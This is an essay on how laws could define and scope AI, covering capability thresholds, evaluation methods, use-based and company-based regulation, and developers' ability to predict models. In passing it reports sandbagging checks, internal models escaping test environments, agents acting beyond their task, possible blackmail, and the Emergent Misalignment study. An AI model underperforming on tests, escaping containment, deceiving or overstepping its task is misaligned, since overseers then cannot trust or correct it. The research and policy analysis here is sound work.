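Annex XIII lists the criteria for designating a model that does not qualify automatically, and only some of them concern ability. Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the data and the training compute, which describe how developers built the model. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, other criteria include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many businesses and people use it. A mediocre model could therefore qualify partly because it is popular. Counting users makes sense if the aim is to prevent widespread harm, but it doesn't measure capability.

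In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation proposed that the US Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, to define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address. CAISI would consult companies and update the definition regularly.

Unlike the EU's wording, a capability threshold would connect the definition to particular harms. But the think tank also wants the category to stay small, and the two aims conflict once a dangerous ability becomes common, because many systems would then qualify.

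### A company threshold, step by step

Leading developers put capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks before any law required them. A framework names a dangerous ability, a way to test for it and the safeguards that the company will use if a model has it. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, which the company described in the model's system card, shows how this works:

1. **Threshold:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
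2. **Test:** in one trial, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average. Those who also had Claude, with its safeguards off, scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic thought a fivefold improvement would mean significant extra risk.
3. **Safeguard:** the company added classifiers, separate models that block dangerous requests and answers about such weapons, and tightened security against theft of the model's parameters.

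The trial result was well short of fivefold. Anthropic used the safeguards anyway because, after testing, it still could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. That is a sensible rule for a regulator to copy, since proof of danger might not come until there has been an accident.

California's SB 53 builds on this practice. Compute and revenue determine which companies must publish a framework, and the framework must describe the company's thresholds for abilities that could cause a catastrophe. The company, not the state, chooses those thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and gives government bodies power to verify their claims. A company could set a threshold that few models would reach, and the main deterrent would be criticism from people who read the framework.

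### Testing one skill or general ability

A regulator can test for one dangerous skill or measure general ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch AI's test for one such skill. When a software company publishes a security fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw and then attack users who haven't received the fix yet. Epoch AI's researchers tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, on this task.

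In an offline test, and without human help, GLM 5.3 built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. It did this for six recent versions of Firefox, a browser with over 200 million users, at about $1,000 per version. A regulator can learn from this what harm is possible and roughly who could afford to cause it.

General indices cover more ground but are harder to connect to a harm. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one number. The underlying method gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values so that this formula comes as close as possible to the models' actual scores:

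predicted score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The parameter *a* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. If a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50 percent.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. The points have no natural meaning, so a legislature that drew its line at 170 would have trouble explaining why. A single number also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Astra, which led the overall index at the time, trailed the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. A regulator worried about computer attacks would want the software engineering score.

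METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to understand. It estimates how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 could finish tasks that take a person around 110 minutes, and that the length of the longest tasks models could finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November 2026 recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

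### Why capability is getting harder to measure

The full title of METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that testers run out of hard enough tasks. In March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had drawn its line at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence which side the model was on.

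Harder tasks take a lot of expert time to make. Timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. According to Faisal, most of the human times for the November tasks are also estimates.

Results also depend on which tasks testers choose. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. A law with a three-hour threshold would have covered GPT-5 only under the new tasks.

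Equal multiples of time do not mean equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is a little over four months of progress. An error of that size is tolerable in forecasting AI progress, but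 it is a bigger problem for a legal threshold, because a regulator has to decide whether a particular model has crossed it.

Tasks that require judgment are harder still to measure. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and the staff judged none of them good enough. The best recent models reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that they are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", Faisal reports.

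### A failed test proves little

A success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do it with the instructions, tools and budget it was given. The Epoch AI researchers could not repeat their Firefox result with Chrome, but Bogaart and colleagues warn that better prompting or a stronger model might change that. The surrounding software also affects scores. When METR ran five models in two test environments, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the older one.

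A model might also do badly on purpose, especially if it recognises that it is being tested. METR looked for this when it evaluated GPT-5 before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of the model's reasoning helped the group conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. These checks help, but METR expects that extending them to more capable models will take considerable work.

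A regulator can allow for abilities that tests miss by setting the legal line below the dangerous level, or by using Anthropic's rule and treating a model as dangerous when a dangerous ability cannot be ruled out. Either approach would cover some models that are not dangerous. That is probably worth accepting for pathogens, where a single mistake could kill many people, but less so for milder harms.

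### Timing, tuning and the moving frontier

Developers need at least a partly trained model before they can test its abilities, and outside results may come much later. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may not measure a model until some time after release, or at all. According to Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

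A law can reduce the delay by requiring developers to test at set points during training and again before they use a model internally. It still needs some other way to identify those developers in advance, such as Heim and Koessler's compute filter.

Developers can also tune a model to the test. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, two fields that laboratories had targeted and in which computers can check answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on work inside two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

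Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that benchmark horizons carry over to messy office work. It is less relevant to misuse, since an attacker can choose a task with a checkable answer, such as whether an exploit works, and try repeatedly. For a law, inflated scores are also a smaller problem than scores that are too low, because a company near the threshold will want a low score if a high one brings extra duties. Companies would find it harder to score low dishonestly if independent testers used secret tasks and had access to the model without its safeguards.

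The EU's comparison with the most advanced models creates a separate problem, because an older model can fall behind as the best ones improve and still be just as dangerous. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model scores about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. Such a model can attack browsers and anyone can download it, but it may never match the most advanced models.

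The AI Act partly addresses this problem. Its compute presumption may cover such a model anyway. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must also wait at least six months after its model is designated, and offer new reasons, before asking for a reassessment. Defining AI by a fixed ability, such as building a working attack on a current browser, would solve the problem more directly. But that definition would cover more and more models, and regulators would need the staff to deal with them.

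### Misuse without surprise

Two hypothetical systems show how capability differs from developer unpredictability. The first is a model that turns security fixes into working attacks. After thousands of trials, its developers can predict its success rate on each type of browser to within a few points, and it has never done anything its user did not ask for. The second is a pharmacy's small chatbot, which cannot write code and scores poorly on every benchmark. Its developers predicted it would give dangerous dosage advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, but it does so in 1 in 200, mostly when customers mix two languages.

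A capability threshold for computer attacks covers the attack model but not the chatbot, while a criterion based on developer unpredictability does the reverse. Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that they are trying to prevent catastrophes and that other laws deal with bad medical advice. But a service that has a million conversations a year and gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 200 does so 5,000 times a year.

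The attack model is dangerous because it reliably does what people ask. Its developers cannot predict which criminals will use it, but that is ignorance about the circumstances of its use, just as the lift's engineers don't know who will press the buttons. Deliberate misuse generally depends on a tool doing what its user wants, so a more predictable tool is often more useful to the person misusing it. For example, a government can track dissidents with accurate face recognition software that behaves as its developers predict.

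Requiring both dangerous ability and unpredictability would still leave out the attack model. The two criteria overlap when developers don't know what their model can do. If GLM 5.3's developers had not expected it to break into Firefox, a law based on unpredictability might have covered it before Epoch AI's experiment. Once the results were public, the developers could forecast that ability much better, which would weaken the case for covering the model under that law. Anyone with $1,000 could still use it to attack a browser.

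## The case for regulating uses and companies instead of defining AI

The criteria so far define AI by a property of the machine or by what its developers know about it. Some lawyers think it is a mistake to look for such a criterion. Schuett cites Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, who argue that the public needs rules against unsafe driving and doesn't need to decide whether a car with autonomous features is a robot. A legislature that agrees can name the causes of a particular risk, regulate certain decisions about people regardless of which software makes them, or regulate the companies that build the most powerful systems.

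### Naming the causes of a risk

Schuett would drop the word "AI" from scope clauses and start from the risk that a law aims to reduce. He sorts the causes of risk into technical approaches (how developers make a system), applications (what people use it for) and capabilities (what it can do). In one of his examples, a law covers "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". Each part of the clause excludes something:

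- Facial recognition means automatically processing images of faces to identify, verify or categorise people. This excludes number-plate readers.
- Law enforcement is the application, so the clause excludes a phone that unlocks when it sees its owner.
- Supervised learning means training on examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs with names attached. This excludes a program that compares faces using a formula somebody wrote by hand.

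A court could settle each point with ordinary evidence, and nobody would have to define intelligence. The clause also addresses the specific worry that a system will learn racial or gender bias from its training data and that the police will act on its mistakes.

Schuett recommends combining elements because each alone is a poor guide to which systems need special rules. Industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects, but only the robots are likely to need such rules. However, every added condition makes a law narrower. If a police supplier trained its system on unlabelled photographs, the example clause would no longer cover it, although the risk of a wrongful arrest might be the same. Legislators can avoid this by listing several techniques or by not mentioning technique.

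The clause does not depend on whether developers can predict what their system will decide. Even if a supplier correctly forecasts that its system will misidentify 1 innocent person in every 1,000 searches, police who run 50,000 searches a year will still place about 50 people under false suspicion.

### Rules for decisions about people

Colorado's 2024 AI law regulated "high-risk" AI systems. In May 2026 the state replaced it with rules on "automated decision-making technology", which take effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

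The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or recommendation, that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The technology does not have to learn or infer anything to be covered. The act applies when the output "materially influences" a decision about education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services.

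The act excludes calculators, databases and spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning. It therefore arguably covers a spreadsheet that sets somebody's benefits without human analysis. But a Medicaid tool like Idaho's would probably fall outside the act anyway, because the act exempts most organisations that federal health privacy law covers.

California went further and removed the term "artificial intelligence" from its privacy rules on automated decisions. One commenter feared that companies would then claim their algorithms were exempt because they were AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that the rules cover any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making.

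Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, a business's decision counts as having human involvement only if a reviewer can interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Ordinary spreadsheets are exempt only if they do not replace human decision-making, so a company that let a formula choose which employees to dismiss would have to comply. The rules apply only to businesses, and the agency made them simpler to implement by removing insurance and criminal justice from its list of significant decisions.

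Annex III of the EU's AI Act also lists uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still require the software to be an AI system, so the list covers only software that passes the inference test.

To illustrate the difference, a simple recruitment program might apply a manager's rule to reject every applicant with less than five years' experience.

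| Rules | What brings software into scope | The recruitment filter | Effect of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Material influence on a listed kind of decision | Probably covered | Can take it out of scope if the reviewer's judgment is independent |
| California's privacy rules | Replacing human decision-making in a listed kind of decision | Covered if nobody reviews the results | Takes it out of scope if the review meets the three conditions |
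| EU AI Act, Annex III | Being an AI system intended for a listed use | Not covered, because a person wrote the whole rule | None, according to the law firm Arthur Cox |

A definition based on developer unpredictability would also exclude the filter, since its author knows exactly whom it will reject. But a rejected applicant may want to know that software made the decision and to correct a mistake in her work history. Colorado lets her do both and ask for a human review. Rules on uses suit this kind of harm because legislators can list it beforehand and have decades of experience with unfair hiring and lending. The EU's rules will take longer to help anyone because their Annex III duties now start in December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains.

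### How much influence counts?

Rules about decisions also have borderline cases. Suppose a recruiter weighs an applicant's CV, an interview and a software score that counts for a tenth of the total. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) offered two tests for whether such a score matters. The first would ignore the score only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental, so the software would probably be covered. The second would allow the score to be ignored if independent factors played a significantly larger role, so the software might not be covered.

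Both standards presume material influence if the recruiter saw the score before deciding and her decision agreed with it. Under the stricter one, the employer could rebut this presumption by showing that she recorded her own judgment before she saw the score, or that the decision rested on another documented cut-off, such as a minimum grade average. Whoever wrote the five-year filter might similarly argue that the company's policy rejected the applicants and the software only applied it.

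If the law regulates uses and companies, the same software can be covered at one company and exempt at another. A definition based on developer unpredictability has a similar weakness, because the result depends on who makes the forecast. But a regulator can check a recruiter's notes more easily than a developer's expectations about a model.

Companies may also decide for themselves that they are exempt. New York City's law on automated hiring tools applies only when employers rely on them substantially. Researchers looked at 391 employers and found bias audits from 5 percent and notices to applicants from 3 percent, according to *Public Comment on CCPA Updates Cyber Risk ADMT and Insurance Regulations* (2025), which the digital rights group CDT submitted to California. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders could not tell. Colorado's presumption should help because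 it makes the employer produce the evidence.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), by contrast, argues that Colorado's act could reach a very broad range of ordinary business activity. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a similar point about a 2025 Texas bill. The bill counted small choices that lead to a larger decision, so an employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Colorado's act excludes advertising, as well as tools that people use only to draft or summarise.

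### Uses that nobody listed

A general-purpose agent is harder to fit into a list of regulated uses. Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an agent to clear her inbox. The inbox contains three job applications, and the agent sends each applicant a rejection. Nobody bought, sold or set up the agent as a recruitment tool.

The EU's rules for an AI system depend on the purpose its provider intended. The law firm Gowling WLG says providers of general-purpose systems must describe the potential uses. Freshfields, another law firm, adds that they can't avoid high-risk status just by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, a customer who uses a general-purpose system for a listed high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. But the firm's owner did not choose that use, and the provider may not have foreseen it.

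Colorado exempts chatbots that provide information or generate content if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using them that way. The agent's provider might rely on that exemption, although sending a rejection is arguably more than generating content.

California's wording fits the inbox case better because whether it applies depends on what happened. The agent replaced a human decision, so the rules would apply if the firm were large enough. However, they require a business to notify people before it uses such technology on them, and the owner could not do so because she had not predicted the use and learned of the rejections only afterwards.

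The best argument for treating unpredictability as what matters is that a list of uses depends on somebody knowing beforehand what the system will do. Schuett saw part of this difficulty. He thought listing applications would be less fruitful for a future system that matched people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and he suggested naming capabilities such as repeated self-improvement.

Some harms also don't involve a decision about a person. An agent might copy a customer database to an outside server because that is the quickest way to finish a task. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's tendency to deceive people would probably arise in training, and that users can rarely detect it. It therefore makes little sense to make users mainly responsible for a model that might blackmail them.

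Defenders of use-based rules can reply that regulators can add new uses to their lists. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) notes that when the Commission first proposed the AI Act, it reserved the right to adjust its list. Laws on fraud, hacking and data protection also apply to uses that no AI statute mentions. This answer is good for compensation and punishment but weaker for oversight, because officials usually add a use to a list after somebody has noticed the harm.

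Developers' duties under use-based rules can also depend on prediction. Colorado requires developers to tell customers about a system's "known limitations" and "known risks". Read literally, the requirement leaves a developer who has tested nothing with very little to disclose. The Colorado Department of Law has asked whether its rules should make developers disclose that they have done no testing.

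### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI companies instead of particular models or uses. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a developer works. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Regulators who examined each model separately could also miss that two models are more dangerous together than either is alone, for example if one is a skilled agent and the other, much weaker, knows unpublished details about making pathogens.

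Some proponents of regulating AI companies compare them with banks. A drug generally stays as safe as it was when it left the factory, but a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe financial product risky. Regulators therefore approve drugs one at a time and supervise banks continuously.

One sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending is a better test than revenue for a laboratory that keeps its models to itself, because such a laboratory might sell very little. The rules would apply before any model was ready for release and would cover models the company used only internally. The Cato Institute refers to recent incidents in which internal models escaped their developers' test environments.

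Regulating companies also avoids a serious problem with defining AI by developer unpredictability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law covers only models with dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for those properties or disclose them. Similarly, if a failed forecast brought a model within the law, developers would have a reason to hide the failure or make no forecasts. A company already covered because of its spending could not escape the law this way. Regulators could require it to report surprising behaviour at regular intervals, without first deciding whether an updated model counts as a new one.

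The proposal still needs some definitions. The sample statute limits the relevant research to models meant to reason at a level "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", the kind of comparison Schuett criticised as imprecise. In practice, the $1 billion spending threshold would mostly determine which companies the statute covers, because few spend that much on anything similar.

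A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the trick would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers.

Regulators who choose which companies to cover still have to decide what those companies must do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration is considering an industry body whose rules would bind all frontier developers. How much this body would improve oversight depends on its standards and whether it could enforce them against its own members.

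### Small developers and open models

A spending threshold misses small companies, some of which may build dangerous systems. Suppose a start-up spends $50 million to distil an open-weight model that can write working computer attacks. Its spending is far below the threshold, and supervising the start-up will not stop people from using the model once they have downloaded it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but they argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. They admit they have no very good answer to the rest of the problem. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

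Both kinds of rule can fail to cover less capable systems. One example is the pharmacy chatbot that gives dangerous dosage advice 50 times as often as its developers forecast. Its company is too small to meet a spending threshold, and Colorado's decision rules probably don't cover the chatbot because it doesn't decide whether a customer gets care. A definition based on developer unpredictability would cover it. A legislature could instead add chatbots to its list of regulated uses. Colorado has partly done this with a separate Chatbot Safety Act, which also takes effect in January 2027 and requires operators of conversational AI services to protect users and report to the Attorney General each year.

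## How well developers predict their models today

Before developers finish a large training run, they can predict very accurately how well the model will guess the next token of a text. They are much less able to predict which skills it will have, and they can hardly predict how it will behave without exact instructions.

The published evidence probably makes developers look worse at predicting their models than they are, because companies write up surprises but usually keep correct forecasts in internal documents. Developers rarely publish the best evidence, which would be dated forecasts made before they saw the results.

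### Pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it does this. To calculate the loss, testers take text the model hasn't seen, note the probability it gave to each token that came next, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so in this example it is 2, as though the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

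Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more training compute. A formula that describes this is called a scaling law, and a common version is:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

In the equation L = E + A/C^α, L is the loss, C is the compute, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used. She finds E, A and α by fitting the curve to small training runs. Suppose these runs give a loss of 2.50 at 10^20 operations, 2.29 at 10^22 and 2.13 at 10^24. The fitted curve has E = 1.5, A = 10 and α = 0.05, and it predicts a loss of 2.00 at 10^26. She learns this before paying for a run a hundred times as large as any she has tried.

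According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

A scaling law holds only for one recipe, meaning a particular architecture, training method and mix of data. When developers change the recipe, they have to train new small models and fit the curve again. They can do that in private, but outsiders can only extrapolate from the models a company has already released.

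### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that modern AI mostly uses the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on very large amounts of data. He wants companies to use perplexity as a shared measure when they set safety limits.

The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out data from OpenAI's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 14 percent a year after it. The factor of seven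 depends on the fit, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

An outsider who used the earlier figures in February to extend the old trend to November would have expected loss to fall by less than 0.02, but at the new rate it fell by nearly 0.12.

OpenAI's own staff were probably much less surprised. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that the bend coincides with a model OpenAI called Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and used the computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, only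 that other explanations have to explain the bend better.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss had barely changed by GPT-5.2, nearly three years after GPT-4, but fell rapidly from GPT-5.3 onwards. A company that fixes its training process and starts larger runs has good reason to expect a lower loss.

So the bend is weak evidence that developers can't predict their models. It doesn't show that they can either, because OpenAI published the results for its 13 models without saying what it had forecast for each. The measurements may also be less exact than the slopes suggest. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits the held-out data set is small, and that the company may not have corrected for a change in its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Splitting the same text differently changes the average per token. The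 philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies used different data, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Outsiders often lack more than a single figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR see a great deal, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help competitors. Even with this access, researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

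### What loss says about ability

A forecast of a model's loss only partly predicts what the model will be able to do, which makes it less useful to an overseer. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining.

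Kaplan says that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. That stage teaches a model, among other things, to solve science problems, write code, and be honest and harmless. The quantity developers forecast best is therefore one they measure before much of the training that matters most to oversight.

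Loss and ability have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the measures had accelerated since 2023. The best fit used one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. They appeared while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026, but METR found no matching change in the trend of Epoch AI's capability index or METR's own.

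METR's possible explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output. Techkoll describes this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. A model that uses a long answer better can score higher on benchmarks without predicting text any better. If the hypothesis is right, a developer who wants to know how capable a model will be has to forecast at least how well it will predict text and how well it will use additional output, and only the first has a well-established scaling law.

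Extending a trend in ability predicts later models only roughly. If o3's time horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025 had kept doubling every seven months, as METR's trend then suggested, the best models would have reached roughly 12 hours by November 2026. They had actually reached about a working week, which is about three times as long, though the comparison is loose because the tasks were different. ErnestScribbler found the doubling times robust in other respects, but could not test whether stronger experts had timed the harder tasks, which could change the doubling times.

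### Sudden jumps

A developer who correctly forecasts a model's average ability may still not know which skills it will acquire. In 2022 Jason Wei and co-authors listed dozens of "emergent" abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that small language models lacked and larger ones had. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which performance is no better than trivial across a range of training compute and then rises sharply at a point nobody knows how to predict.

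Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a test asks for ten-digit answers and gives no credit unless every digit is right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, its share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent, so the score seems to jump even though the model improved gradually. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, Schaeffer and his co-authors found that more than 92 percent of the reported jumps appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

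Schaeffer's explanation is convincing for many of the reported cases, but it doesn't remove the practical problem. Money sent to an account number with one wrong digit out of ten still goes to the wrong place. Developers can, however, use the explanation to forecast, by tracking the quantity that changes smoothly, such as accuracy per digit, and calculating when the whole answer will usually be right.

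Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI made a forecast of this kind, predicting the model's success on groups of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute. Most of the predictions were close, though GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. The trend from earlier models was misleading on another test, in which models had to judge whether a bet that turned out badly had been wise given the odds. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well.

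All these forecasts require a test for the ability in question, so developers can't track progress towards a skill nobody has thought to measure. Jakub Pachocki, who has more internal data than almost anyone, said in November 2026 that he doesn't know which capabilities will come next. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, went further and claimed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Nobody outside the companies can check that claim, but no published forecast contradicts it. Pachocki does make broader predictions, and Lorica reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could come as early as 2027.

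The word "emergence" would be a poor choice for a statute, because emergence in the complexity scientist's sense makes a system easier to predict. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses the word in that sense, for cases where a few high-level variables can replace a detailed description of many parts, as temperature replaces a description of the motion of molecules.

### One question at a time

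A model's average score doesn't show which questions it will get right, so some researchers try to predict its result on each question. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Each scale measured something a question demands, such as logical reasoning or specialist knowledge. They then used a model's past successes and failures to learn how well it performed on each demand, and predicted its results on other questions.

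The predictions were about 88 percent accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure should be judged against a simple baseline, since always predicting success for a model that gets 75 percent of questions right is correct 75 percent of the time. Still, the method shows why a model is likely to fail, which a single benchmark score does not. In related work, Fithian let the relation between human working time and difficulty for AI follow a curve, and his estimates predicted held-out results better than estimates that assume a straight line.

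Both methods learn from the model's own results, so developers can't use them until the model exists. They also need questions with right answers. A doctor could use such a predictor to decide which of a chatbot's diagnoses to double-check, but she could not use it to predict whether the chatbot might flatter a patient or hide a mistake.

### Rare behaviour

Developers predict a model's behavior better when they know which behavior to look for and only need to estimate how often it will occur. This is still difficult because a company may test the model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to millions of people.

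*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, shows how to get more information from a small test. For each prompt, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. If a tester runs each prompt once, a prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and one with a probability of 1 in 10 billion will almost certainly both produce harmless answers, so an ordinary test would record them as identical even though the first is much more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour.

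The highest of these probabilities follow a regular pattern, which let the researchers use 900 prompts to forecast the worst risk among 90,000. For misuse, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a company that forecasts 100 dangerous answers a month might get 10 or 1,000. The forecast is still good enough to tell a negligible problem from a serious one, and it is far better than assuming that a behaviour nobody saw in testing won't occur. The method works only if the prompts people send after release resemble those in the test. Attackers search for prompts that don't, and a new product can attract users the testers never thought of.

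### Behaviour nobody was looking for

The most troubling surprises involve conduct that developers had no reason to measure. Jan Betley and colleagues reported one in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or AI.

When the researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi leaders or gave dangerous advice. It did this in about 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions, and about 6 percent on a larger set the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o did not do it on the selected questions. Another version was trained on the same flawed code, but in conversations where the user asked for it for a computer security class. That version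 mostly didn't do it either, so the effect depended on the apparent purpose of writing the code as well as on its flaws.

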